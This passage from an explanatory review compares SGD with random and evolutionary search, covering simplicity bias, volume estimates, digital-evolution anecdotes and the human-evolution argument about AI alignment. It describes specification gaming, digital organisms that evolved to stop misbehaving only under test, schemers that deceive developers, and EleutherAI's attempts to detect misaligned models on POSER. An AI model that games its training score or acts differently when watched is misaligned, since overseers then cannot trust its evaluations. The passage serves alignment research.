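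To measure this, the researchers used a tiny network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, and a function gives one answer for each, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions (about $3 \times 10^{38}$). The network can express almost all of them. The researchers sampled up to ten billion parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

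If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly contain no repeats. In fact some functions appeared again and again. The probability of the function at rank $r$, counting from the most common, was close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r},$$

so the most common function came up in about 1% of draws. Applied to every function, the formula implies that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws can check only the top ten or so.

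The common functions were all simple. The main measure of complexity came from data compression and was low for functions whose lists of answers had repeating patterns. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results, and the choice of distribution for the parameters made little difference. A larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs showed the same bias towards simple functions.

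This bias helps only if the right answer is simple. When the researchers trained the small network on complex, random-looking functions, it generalised badly. To explain why trained networks generalise, they also had to assume that SGD samples almost evenly from the parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly.

### Comparing probabilities function by function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained it a million times from different random starting points and stopped each run once the network classified every training image correctly. After each run, they recorded its answers on the same 100 test images. They treated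 each distinct list of 100 answers as one function and estimated its probability under SGD as the share of runs that produced it.

They also needed each function's probability under guess and check. Running guess and check on 10,000 images was infeasible, so they used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. When such a network's parameters are random, its outputs on any set of images follow a joint bell curve, known as a *Gaussian process*. The correlations between outputs depend on the architecture and on how similar the images are.

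This makes it possible to calculate what fitting the training data does to the other outputs. Suppose the outputs on one training image and one test image each have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. If the training output has to equal 1, the test output follows a bell curve with

$$\text{mean} = \rho, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - \rho^2.$$

If the images are similar and $\rho$ is 0.9, the test output has the same sign as the training output about 98% of the time. If $\rho$ is 0, the training output provides no information about the test output. With 10,000 training images, the calculation uses all the correlations at once.

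The two sets of probabilities agreed closely. The same few tens of functions, out of about $10^{30}$, accounted for 90% of the total probability under both methods, and each function's two probabilities were typically within a factor of ten of each other. The average error on the test images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. The researchers found similar agreement with other gradient-based methods, other architectures and other data, including film reviews.

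The agreement is a little less surprising than it seems from those numbers. Both methods make about two mistakes in 100, so they nearly always produce functions with very few mistakes. Mingard and colleagues also found that some images were much harder than others, and that mistakes on different images were roughly independent. If the same images are hard for both methods, they will tend to produce the same common functions at similar rates.

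A million runs were also too few to measure how often SGD produces rare functions, so Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that SGD avoids functions with many errors as strongly as random sampling does. This limits the result's use for safety, where a policy that appears once in ten million runs could matter. The approximation assumes infinite width, so a network of modest size might behave differently under random sampling.

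### Guess and check on a handful of images

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues found networks by guess and check. They drew every parameter uniformly at random from between −1 and 1, repeating until a network classified all the training images correctly. With small training sets, these networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by SGD, and so did networks found by another search method that doesn't use gradients. They concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the search method.

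Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argued that this comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. They used each method to produce 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small image-recognition network, that correctly classified 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from parameters between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, its networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard starting distribution, SGD's average rose to as much as 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed.

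The starting distribution matters to SGD because of how the loss works. Let $m$ be the network's output for the correct digit minus its output for the wrong one. The loss on an image is

$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m}),$$

and its slope with respect to $m$ has size $1/(1+e^{m})$. At $m = 0.1$ the slope is about 0.48, but at $m = 20$ it is about two billionths. Large starting parameters produce large outputs, so $m$ becomes large almost as soon as the network classifies an image correctly, and SGD practically stops. The boundary between the two classes may still pass very close to the training images. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the parameters in a layer of this network by ten changes the size of the outputs but not which one is larger.

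Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but SGD kept lowering the loss by moving the decision boundary away from the training images. As it did so, nearly all of the networks improved on new images.

The two methods therefore used different training scores. Guess and check accepted any network with no training errors, while SGD went on selecting for a lower loss. Guess and check might do better if it also required a low loss, but so few random networks had one that Peleg and Hein could hardly compare the methods at equal loss. They had adjusted the loss so that scaling up the parameters would not lower it. When they stopped SGD after one pass through the data, both methods produced a similar range of losses, and SGD's networks still did better at the same loss. The difference in scores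 can explain only part of SGD's advantage.

Wider networks generalised better under SGD but not under guess and check, and randomly sampling their parameters was no more likely to produce a fit to the data. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Extra layers made generalisation worse under guess and check and either worse or no better under SGD, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

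These experiments used at most 32 training images in two classes. Random guesses would label all of 16 images correctly one time in 65,536, and all of 32 images about one time in 4.3 billion, so guess and check soon becomes impractical. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, and deeper networks often do better with plenty of data.

### What theory predicts about width, depth and data

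Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent, using a problem called *matrix factorisation*. The learner sees a few measurements of a hidden matrix, each a weighted sum of its entries, and has to predict the results of other measurements. It represents the matrix as a product $W_d \cdots W_2 W_1$, much like the layers of a network, sometimes with a non-linear function between the factors.

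In the experiments, the hidden matrix had five rows and five columns, and every row was a multiple of the same row. Such a matrix has *rank one* and can be specified with nine numbers. The learner had 15 measurements, which could be enough to recover a rank-one matrix. If the learner allowed any matrix, however, it had 25 entries to determine, and the measurements left ten degrees of freedom.

Their first theorem is about width. It covers linear networks and non-linear functions such as tanh, for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. For fixed thresholds of success, it shows that as the width $k$ grows,

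$$P(\text{generalises} \mid \text{fits the data}) - P(\text{generalises}) \to 0.$$

In a very wide network, guess and check therefore does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. If the prior is a bell curve, the difference between the two shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$ as the width $k$ grows. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent with small starting parameters succeeds in a two-layer linear case, so guess and check is provably worse there.

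Random sampling fails completely here for the same reason as in the $\rho = 0$ case above. As the layers get wider, the entries of the random product become independent, so fitting the training measurements gives no information about the others. Similar images produce correlated outputs, so random sampling could still do well in Mingard and colleagues' infinitely wide networks.

Depth has the opposite effect in linear networks. The product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so a deep linear network's prior is concentrated on such matrices. Alexander and colleagues proved that if the hidden matrix has rank one and the random product has a fixed overall size, the probability that parameter settings that fit the data will generalise badly falls at least as fast as $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of layers. In Peleg and Hein's image networks, by contrast, extra layers made random networks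 less likely to fit the data, which they took as a sign that deeper networks produce more complex functions. So depth can help or hurt guess and check, depending on which functions it makes more common.

The width theorem also assumes that the required training loss stays fixed as the network grows. Alexander and colleagues do not rule out that requiring a lower loss for wider networks would restore good generalisation.

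The amount of data matters as well. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, studied random networks that fit their training data, with parameters that can take any value in a range. Suppose a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ could explain the data, but the search draws from larger networks of width $W$ and depth $D$. With $n$ training examples, the error rate of a random network that fits them is, with high probability, at most about

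$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The proof shows that the small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, so the settings that compute nearly the right function fill a large volume. Earlier proofs for deep networks had mostly relied on parameters with a limited set of possible values.

For example, if $w = 5$, $d = 2$, $W = 100$ and $D = 3$, the numerator is 3,000, so the bound is useful only with many thousands of examples. It gives no guarantee for 16 or 32 images, where SGD did much better than guess and check. For a fixed amount of data, the bound also gets weaker as the network gets wider. Madhow and Wang prove a similar bound for data with some wrong labels, even though the random network has to fit those labels too.

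### Counting networks that guess and check cannot reach

Pakman and colleagues studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, most of which are far too large for guess and check. Each parameter in their networks is either −1 or 1, so the volume of a class of networks is the number of parameter settings in it. Their base network has 75,958 parameters and therefore about $10^{22,866}$ possible settings.

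They estimated how many settings have each combination of training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$, a number they write as $g(A,Q)$. Their technique, the *Wang–Landau algorithm*, comes from statistical physics. It begins with the same estimate of $g$ for every combination and then takes a random walk through the settings:

1. Flip a few parameters, usually between three and nine, to get a candidate setting.
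2. Measure the candidate's accuracy on the training and test images.
3. Move to the candidate with probability $\min(1, g_{\text{current}}/g_{\text{candidate}})$. The walk always accepts a move to a combination that seems rarer, and often refuses one that seems more common.
4. Multiply the estimate of $g$ for wherever the walk now is by a factor $f$, which starts at about 2.7. This makes the walk less likely to come back soon.
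5. When the walk has visited every combination about equally often, replace $f$ with its square root and start counting visits again. Stop when $f$ is almost 1.

An ordinary random walk would spend nearly all its time among the most common networks, but here the growing estimates push the walk away from them. Once it visits every combination equally often, the estimates must be proportional to the true numbers, because they exactly cancel the differences between those numbers. Finding the most common test accuracy requires only the ratios between the numbers.

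To save time, the researchers divided the range of accuracies into overlapping parts, ran a separate walk in each, and let neighbouring walks swap settings. They also restricted the search to networks with at most five training errors and to a band of test accuracies around the most common value, which they located with trial runs. The slowest case still took 645 hours, with almost a billion steps per walk.

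Nearly all networks with no training errors have a test accuracy close to the most common one, so guess and check would almost always find a network with about that accuracy. On MNIST with 30 training images, the most common accuracy was 28.5% for the base network, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The tasks had ten classes, so guessing labels at random would score 10%.

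The table gives the gap between gradient descent and random sampling in percentage points. It also gives the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST is a similar collection of pictures of clothes.

| Images and network | Gap, 30 images | Gap, 300 images | Gap, 600 images | Error ratio, 30 images | Error ratio, 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
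| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30 in every case, but it didn't always shrink steadily. For the deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. These figures are for gradient descent that uses all the training images at every step. With SGD, which used a tenth or a sixth of them at a time, the gap rose slightly between 300 and 600 images in three of the six cases. Repeated training runs often differed by several points, so the small rises may be noise.

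The trend is less clear when measured by error ratios. With more data, both methods approach 100% accuracy, which leaves less room for a gap in percentage points. On MNIST, random sampling made about 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and about twice as many with 600, so gradient descent's advantage grew by this measure. On Fashion-MNIST, its advantage shrank by both measures.

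Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's own bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the data increase. Their results fit this conclusion reasonably well on Fashion-MNIST and less well on MNIST. The experiments used small networks with an unusual restriction on their parameters and training sets of at most 600 images, so extrapolating the trend to a language model would be very speculative.

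### Studies in which typical solutions win

Other researchers have used similar counting methods and found that random sampling does at least as well as SGD. They use *entropy*, a term from physics, to mean the logarithm of a volume in parameter space, so a high-entropy solution is a typical one, the kind random sampling would find.

In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) applied the Wang–Landau algorithm to a small network that learned to classify points on a spiral. Among networks with no training errors, the typical ones had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied four tasks with methods from molecular simulation. At a low training loss, typical networks generally did better on new data than networks trained by SGD or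 similar methods. The 2026 journal version reports a larger advantage in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one example the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues attribute the conflict with Peleg and Hein's results to the amount of data, and say that Yang and colleagues' experiments used a lot of it. Their own results only partly support this explanation, because gradient descent still performed better in every case with 600 images.

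Width may also explain part of the difference. Madhow and Wang's bound fits Yang and colleagues' finding about narrow networks, since the bound requires more data for wider networks. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments with 600 images, doubling the width of the hidden layer reduced the gap on MNIST but increased it on Fashion-MNIST. Researchers could test this explanation by varying the number of images and the width separately.

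### Good test accuracy can hide differences

These experiments mostly measure accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data. By that standard, the "go right" policy in the coin game generalises perfectly. Even if well-generalising policies fill nearly all the volume, we don't know how that volume divides between "go right" and "go to the coin".

Pakman and colleagues also note, of the volume hypothesis, that whether a network generalises well depends on the new data it is tested on, so the training set alone doesn't determine which networks belong to the "good" volume. They regard the bias towards simple functions as more fundamental, because a random draw from the prior has that bias whatever the test.

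Networks that do equally well on ordinary tests can also respond differently to further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared typical networks with networks trained by AdamW, a widely used refinement of SGD, on arithmetic problems. After both had learned to generalise, the researchers made them memorise new, noisy data. The typical networks still got about 95% of the original test problems right, while the AdamW-trained ones fell to about 75%.

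A more direct test for misalignment would use training data that two rules fit equally well. For example, every 0 in the training set could be red and every 7 blue, so that a network could learn either the shape or the colour. Researchers could then test the trained networks on blue 0s and red 7s, and compare how often SGD produces networks that follow the colour with how often guess and check does. With 16 training images, guess and check would still be practical.

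Matching proportions from the two methods would support using prior mass to predict which of two tied policies SGD returns. If the proportions differed, the formula for guess and check would fail to predict SGD's results even in this simple case. In either case, the result might not carry over to schemers, because choosing between shape and colour is much simpler than having a goal and planning how to achieve it.

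### The volume around one trained network

Some researchers use "volume" to mean the size of the region around a single trained network in which its behaviour stays nearly the same. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) call this the *local volume* in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. Pakman and colleagues instead define the volume hypothesis in terms of the total volume of all the networks that fit the data and generalise well.

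The total volume can be large even if every local volume is small. For example, rearranging the hidden units in a layer of 64, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. This gives up to 64 factorial, or about $10^{89}$, copies of the same network in different parts of parameter space, and the local volume covers only the region around one of them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues more generally that the volume hypothesis can be true even if individual regions are small, as long as enough regions generalise similarly.

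To estimate a local volume, Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained parameters and move in a random direction until the network's outputs have changed by a set amount. They repeat this for many directions. If $r$ is the distance travelled and $n$ is the number of parameters, the volume of the region is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r^n\,],$$

the average over all directions. They then weight the region by the distribution from which the network's starting parameters came, so that the result is the probability of landing in it with one random draw.

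For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimate was one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. That is about as unlikely as every parameter independently meeting a condition that has a one in several hundred billion chance of being met. Guess and check would never find this particular region. But the estimate doesn't give the chance of finding another network that is equally good, or even one that behaves the same way.

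The estimate is also probably much too low. With 31 million parameters, a direction in which the network tolerates a 1% larger change adds about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much to the average. So a few very long directions can account for almost all of the volume, and a random sample will nearly always miss them. The simplest version of the method is correct on average over all possible samples, but a typical sample gives an answer too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

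Scherlis and Belrose improve the volume estimate with importance sampling, using information from training to sample more often from directions in which the region extends farther. The method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, so a larger estimate is generally more accurate. Importance sampling did produce larger estimates, but Scherlis and Belrose don't know how far these remain below the true volume.

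The estimates can still be useful for comparing networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another with an extra reward for mistakes on held-out images, so that it fitted its training data but generalised badly. The second network had the larger local volume for much of training but the smaller one by the end. The order changed at about the time its errors on new images began to grow. They would expect this if simpler, better-generalising functions take up more of parameter space.

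They doubt the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, that training samples networks exactly in proportion to their prior probability and how well they fit the data. They find a weaker version more plausible, in which training samples fairly between separate low-loss regions but not within each one. To test this, they suggest estimating the volume of starting points that lead to a given behaviour after training. This volume would be close to the probability that SGD produces the behaviour, which is what a developer needs to know.

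Scherlis and Belrose also hoped that local volume could help detect scheming and other hidden behaviour. A strategic policy might depend on more precise parameters, so small random changes would disrupt it more. EleutherAI, their research group, later tested this idea on POSER, a benchmark of models trained to be aligned or misaligned.

EleutherAI tested whether adding random noise to the parameters would change misaligned models more than aligned ones. The misaligned models instead changed slightly less on average, and the difference was too unreliable to separate the two groups well. Adding large amounts of noise to the models' internal activations, as POSER had done, changed the misaligned models more and separated the groups much better.

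EleutherAI also tested whether local volume could identify individual inputs on which a model was behaving abnormally. It scored each method by the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen abnormal input as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Treating a small local volume as a sign of abnormality scored 0.38, a more elaborate version scored 0.57, and a method based on the model's activations scored 0.76.

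EleutherAI stopped working on local volume after these results and earlier failures to use it to learn about inductive biases. It suggested that parameters are too hard to interpret for their sensitivity to be informative, and began studying how changes in the training data affect a model's behaviour.

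## What evolutionary search has found: simulated creatures, robots and humans

Image classifiers that score equally well mostly do the same thing. Evolutionary search has a longer record on tasks where a policy has to act, such as moving a body or repairing a program. On these tasks, high-scoring policies can behave in visibly different ways.

*Digital evolution* uses a genetic algorithm to copy, mutate and select "genomes", which can encode a network's parameters, the shape of a body or a piece of code. Engineers usually choose which copies to keep with a *fitness function*, another name for a training score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of results that surprised the researchers who ran the searches.

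### Falling instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. The bodies and networks evolved together. On land, a creature's score was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

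A creature needs a suitable body and well-timed joints to walk, but a tall tower can pick up speed just by falling over. Sims removed this advantage by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

A later researcher, Krcah, tried to evolve creatures that jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored creatures by the height reached by the block that started lowest. The search found a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air. It scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping. In both versions the unintended policies outscored the intended ones, so a longer search would have made the problem worse, as in the two-class example.

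A score can also be wrong because of how the scoring code is written. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When the tests for a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely the output matched target files. One program deleted those files, which gave every program in the population a perfect score.

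A correct reward can still allow an unintended policy. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but the two always alternated. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored what the objects looked like. They got the maximum score by doing the opposite of whatever had worked last time. As with the coin that is always on the right, the fix was to vary the training situations, here by randomising the order.

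### Spinning towards the light

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors. The search set the strengths of the connections between sensors and wheels, and the score rewarded reaching a light. A well-known design connects each sensor to the opposite wheel, so the robot keeps turning towards the light. Many evolved robots instead spun in lopsided loops that drifted towards the light, and others reversed into it.

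Watson and Ficici found that spinning took up an extremely large part of the space of possible settings, while the classic design needed a delicate balance and took up only a tiny part. Of the 32 cases, this one is closest to the formula for guess and check, in which, among policies that reach the same score, those with more prior mass are more likely to be found.

This isn't a clean test, however, because spinning may have won partly by scoring better. It worked at higher motor speeds, tolerated differences between robots and got stuck in corners less often. The networks have so few connections that researchers could draw settings at random and count the successful robots of each kind to see how much of the result prior mass explains.

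### Programs that stopped when tested

Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations. These organisms are small programs that copy themselves, and they could run and replicate faster by performing certain computational tasks. To keep faster replication from confusing the results, the system paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

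Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Only mutants that happened to stop on those inputs survived, so the organisms did not need to understand that they were being tested.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. Replication rates still rose, though less, because organisms now performed the forbidden tasks at random, only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

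A simple model shows why more testing might not have been enough. Suppose a mutant performs the forbidden task on a fraction $q$ of occasions, gains an advantage proportional to $q$ outside the test, and has to get through $n$ independent tests without performing it. Its expected advantage is proportional to

$$q(1-q)^n,$$

which is greatest at $q = 1/(n+1)$. With one test, the most successful mutant misbehaves half the time and passes half the time. With 99 tests, it misbehaves 1% of the time and still passes 37% of the time.

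Extra tests here make the bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it, because the search keeps producing new candidates rather than choosing from a fixed list. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the normal environment and deleting any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

### What 32 stories can establish

The stories show that simple search can produce policies that exploit a faulty score, rely on shortcuts that fit the training data, or behave differently under test, even when the policies do no planning. They don't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and picked their favourites from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the searches that worked as intended.

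The literature is also biased in the other direction, because researchers usually correct the score, run the search again and publish only the final result, which leaves out many failures. Lehman and colleagues think that a gap between the intended score and the actual one is probably the most common source of surprise in their field, but they base this on experience and suggest a survey to measure it.

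Fixing the score usually worked once someone had watched what the policies did, but it failed in a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

### Simple search on simulated robots

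Control experiments give better evidence about frequency because researchers can repeat them many times. Mania and colleagues used a stripped-down evolution strategy, which they called random search. Their policies were also simple, with no hidden layers, and each action was a weighted sum of the sensor readings.

This was enough for standard tests in which simulated bodies learn to walk, run or swim. Researchers usually counted a reward of 6,000 as success on the humanoid test. The best linear policy averaged about 11,600, and Mania and colleagues knew of no higher published result.

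The method took little compute, so it was run with 100 random seeds per task. It succeeded about 70% of the time on five of the six tasks and 20% of the time on the sixth. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. Training was slower on the seeds that produced these gaits, so the random choices made during a run affected both the kind of policy it found and how quickly it improved.

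The search method also affects which behaviours emerge. Salimans and colleagues found that evolution strategies produced humanoids that walked sideways or backwards, which they never saw with TRPO, a policy-gradient method. Evolution strategies needed three to ten times as much data as A3C, another gradient-based method, to match its final scores on most Atari games, but each step took less computation.

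Evolution strategies can also exploit faulty scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how a team at the University of Freiburg used them to train an agent on the Atari game Q\*bert. The agent found a bug that even the game's original developers had not known about. After a certain sequence of moves, the game stayed on the first level and kept awarding points. This raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

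### A preference for sturdy policies

The blurred score that evolution strategies climb, an average over a cloud of settings, favours the sturdier of two policies with the same score. If the score is smooth and the noise $\sigma$ is small, the blurred score is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon) \approx F(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial \theta_i^2}.$$

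At a peak the second derivatives are negative, and a sharper peak has second derivatives of larger magnitude, so evolution strategies can favour a broad peak over a higher, sharper one. For example, they favour a policy that scores 9 and has neighbours averaging 8 over one that scores 10 but has neighbours averaging 6.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, using artificial landscapes with two parameters. In one, a ring of high scores surrounded a hole where the score was lowest. With a lot of noise, the search settled in the middle of the hole, because most of the parameter settings it sampled then lay on the ring. With very little noise, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as ordinary gradient-following did.

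On another landscape, a wide cloud of samples crossed a gap where every score was zero, which had stopped gradient-following. Digital organisms have crossed such gaps too. Richard Lenski and colleagues evolved some that could check whether two numbers were equal, and two of the successful lineages had passed through mutations that halved their fitness.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues then compared policies for a simulated humanoid from evolution strategies, a genetic algorithm and TRPO. All had about 167,000 parameters and earned a reward of about 6,000. For each method, they took ten policies, made 1,000 copies of each with randomly perturbed parameters, and divided the median reward of the copies by the reward of the original. Policies from evolution strategies kept significantly more of their reward than the others. TRPO's policies came second, although TRPO adds no noise to the parameters,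 so optimizing the average reward of perturbed copies, as evolution strategies do, can't be the only thing that makes a policy robust to perturbation.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that, as the number of parameters grows, the steps taken by evolution strategies become the same as those of the *finite-difference* method, which estimates the slope by nudging the parameters. Both methods follow the ordinary gradient if the noise is small enough, and according to the paper, they are unlikely to succeed if it is larger. This weakens the explanation based on blurring, but the difference in sturdiness that Lehman, Chen and colleagues measured still needs to be explained. Training with several noise levels from the same starting points would show whether more noise produces sturdier policies.

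Search can also favour the sturdier of two policies with identical scores, even when nobody designed it to. In early experiments that evolved computer programs, the programs filled up with junk code that did nothing. A random change to a program that is 90% junk usually hits the junk, so most of its offspring still work. Programs with more junk therefore became more common, although they were no better at the task.

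Like guess and check, evolution strategies tend to favour policies that occupy more of parameter space, but only the region around the current parameters matters. Policies also only need to be robust to parameter noise on training inputs. In the coin game, if the coin is never in the middle of the level during training, noise that changes what a policy does when the coin is there doesn't lower the policy's score. Likewise, a schemer's rule for when to defect could be robust or fragile without affecting its score. A preference for robust policies therefore gives no general reason to expect aligned ones.

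### The argument from human evolution

Human evolution is the most widely discussed case of evolutionary search. Natural selection favoured genes that helped their carriers leave more descendants, but people mostly pursue other things, such as food, sex, friendship and status, and many use contraception.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this a central argument of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' summary, the chapter is a reply to the natural idea that selecting AI systems for friendly responses will produce friendly systems.

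Soares gave a short version on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat well, but once people had the technology to make Oreos and Doritos, the same taste led them away from healthy food. New options widened a small gap between what people pursued and what had helped them in the ancestral environment. In this argument, the taste for sugar is a proxy goal, and technology changes the environment, as moving the coin does in the game. Soares expects that the helpfulness of today's AI systems probably won't carry over to the future either.

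In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell objects that humans are an enormous success by evolutionary standards, because intelligence greatly increased their numbers. He also argues that if intelligent species commonly lost interest in reproducing, we should find traces of some that died out.

This counts against the claim that such failures are usually fatal, but a high score so far doesn't show what goal someone is pursuing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The evolution argument sucks* (2026) observed that people have far more children than chance would produce but far fewer than they could. The commenter would call an AI system with a similar relationship to its training signal misaligned, which fits the definition of a misaligned policy.

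### Genomes and brains

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) objects that evolution searches over genomes, which set up a brain's learning process and its sources of reward. The brain then learns for a lifetime. At a conservative estimate of two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the 20 years that evolution takes to make one. Evolution can't correct what the person is learning during that time.

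Each person's brain learns from scratch, and modern humans have much the same reward circuits as ancestral humans but different experiences. Pope therefore compares the two groups to two training runs on different data, whereas the worry about AI is that a single trained system will behave differently after deployment. To repeat evolution's failure, developers would have to build a learner whose own training signal left out their goals, give it about a billion times more optimisation than their outer search, and never supervise it.

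*The evolution argument sucks* adds that a genome could hardly specify an adult who wants something as abstract as genetic fitness in every environment. Evolution's failure to do this is only weak evidence about SGD, because SGD sets the parameters of the finished system directly. Developers would face a comparable task if they had to produce an aligned system by choosing only its architecture and training settings. The post accepts only the weakest version of the argument, that a process can select for one thing and produce something that pursues another.

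In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz answered that understanding how one case happened is no reason to ignore it, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. A commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, another LessWrong post, accepted most of its corrections about biology but still thought natural selection was a reasonable analogy. A commenter on the 2026 post argued that its main point doesn't depend on evolution, which is only one example of how a low training loss doesn't determine a system's behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

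That is a fair defence of the general point, but it means evolution can't be used to estimate how likely misalignment is. Humans are only one example. Even if training runs were drawn from the same distribution as human evolution, one misaligned result would be unsurprising at any misalignment rate from about 5% to 100%, and Pope's objection is a good reason to doubt that the distribution is the same.

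Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection differs from gradient descent. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, they note that natural selection could store only about 750 megabytes in DNA, at a few bits per generation, while gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters on every batch of text. They think this difference makes matters worse. Our ancestors, they argue, benefited from looking honest before they were clever enough to know when lying was safe, and a genome had no room for a complete guide to lying. Genes for real friendship were a simpler way to make them look honest. Gradient descent has room for a vast number of conversational patterns, so it is under less pressure to produce a system that really cares.

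Hubinger's argument about schemers says that a bias towards simplicity favours deception, whereas the supplement's argument says that it favoured honesty in early humans. They differ because Hubinger assumes a model that already understands its developers and can plan, so it needs little extra ability to deceive them, while early humans would have needed genes for that ability. The supplement's argument therefore depends on when a model learns to deceive well, which can't be determined from the human case.

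### Natural selection or breeding

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, compares AI training to dog breeding. Like AI developers, breeders choose the environment and the traits they reward, and most breeds now hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay argues that SGD should work even better because it adjusts every parameter instead of relying on random mutations, and because it can teach a network concepts, such as human welfare, that no genome contains. The essay admits that understanding a concept doesn't guarantee acting on it, and that superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners they liked better.

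Breeding resembles neural network training more closely than natural selection does in one important respect, because developers, like breeders, can see a bad result and change what they reward. Sims and Krcah also chose the environment and the score, but their searches still produced towers that fell over instead of walking. They could correct the score because a falling tower looks nothing like a walking animal. Developers get no such warning when an unintended policy behaves just like the intended one throughout training.

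## Random and evolutionary search around pretrained language models

Guess and check can improve a language model that gradient descent has already trained on a large amount of text (*pretraining*), though it would never find a working one from scratch. The search can draw parameter settings from a narrow bell curve centred on the pretrained ones, instead of from a broad prior over the whole space. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) found that around large models, many of these nearby settings beat the original on particular tasks, and they call such a neighbourhood a thicket.

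### How common better settings are

Gan and Isola define *solution density* as the probability that a random perturbation $\epsilon$ improves the model's score $s$ by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = P_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[\,s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\,].$$

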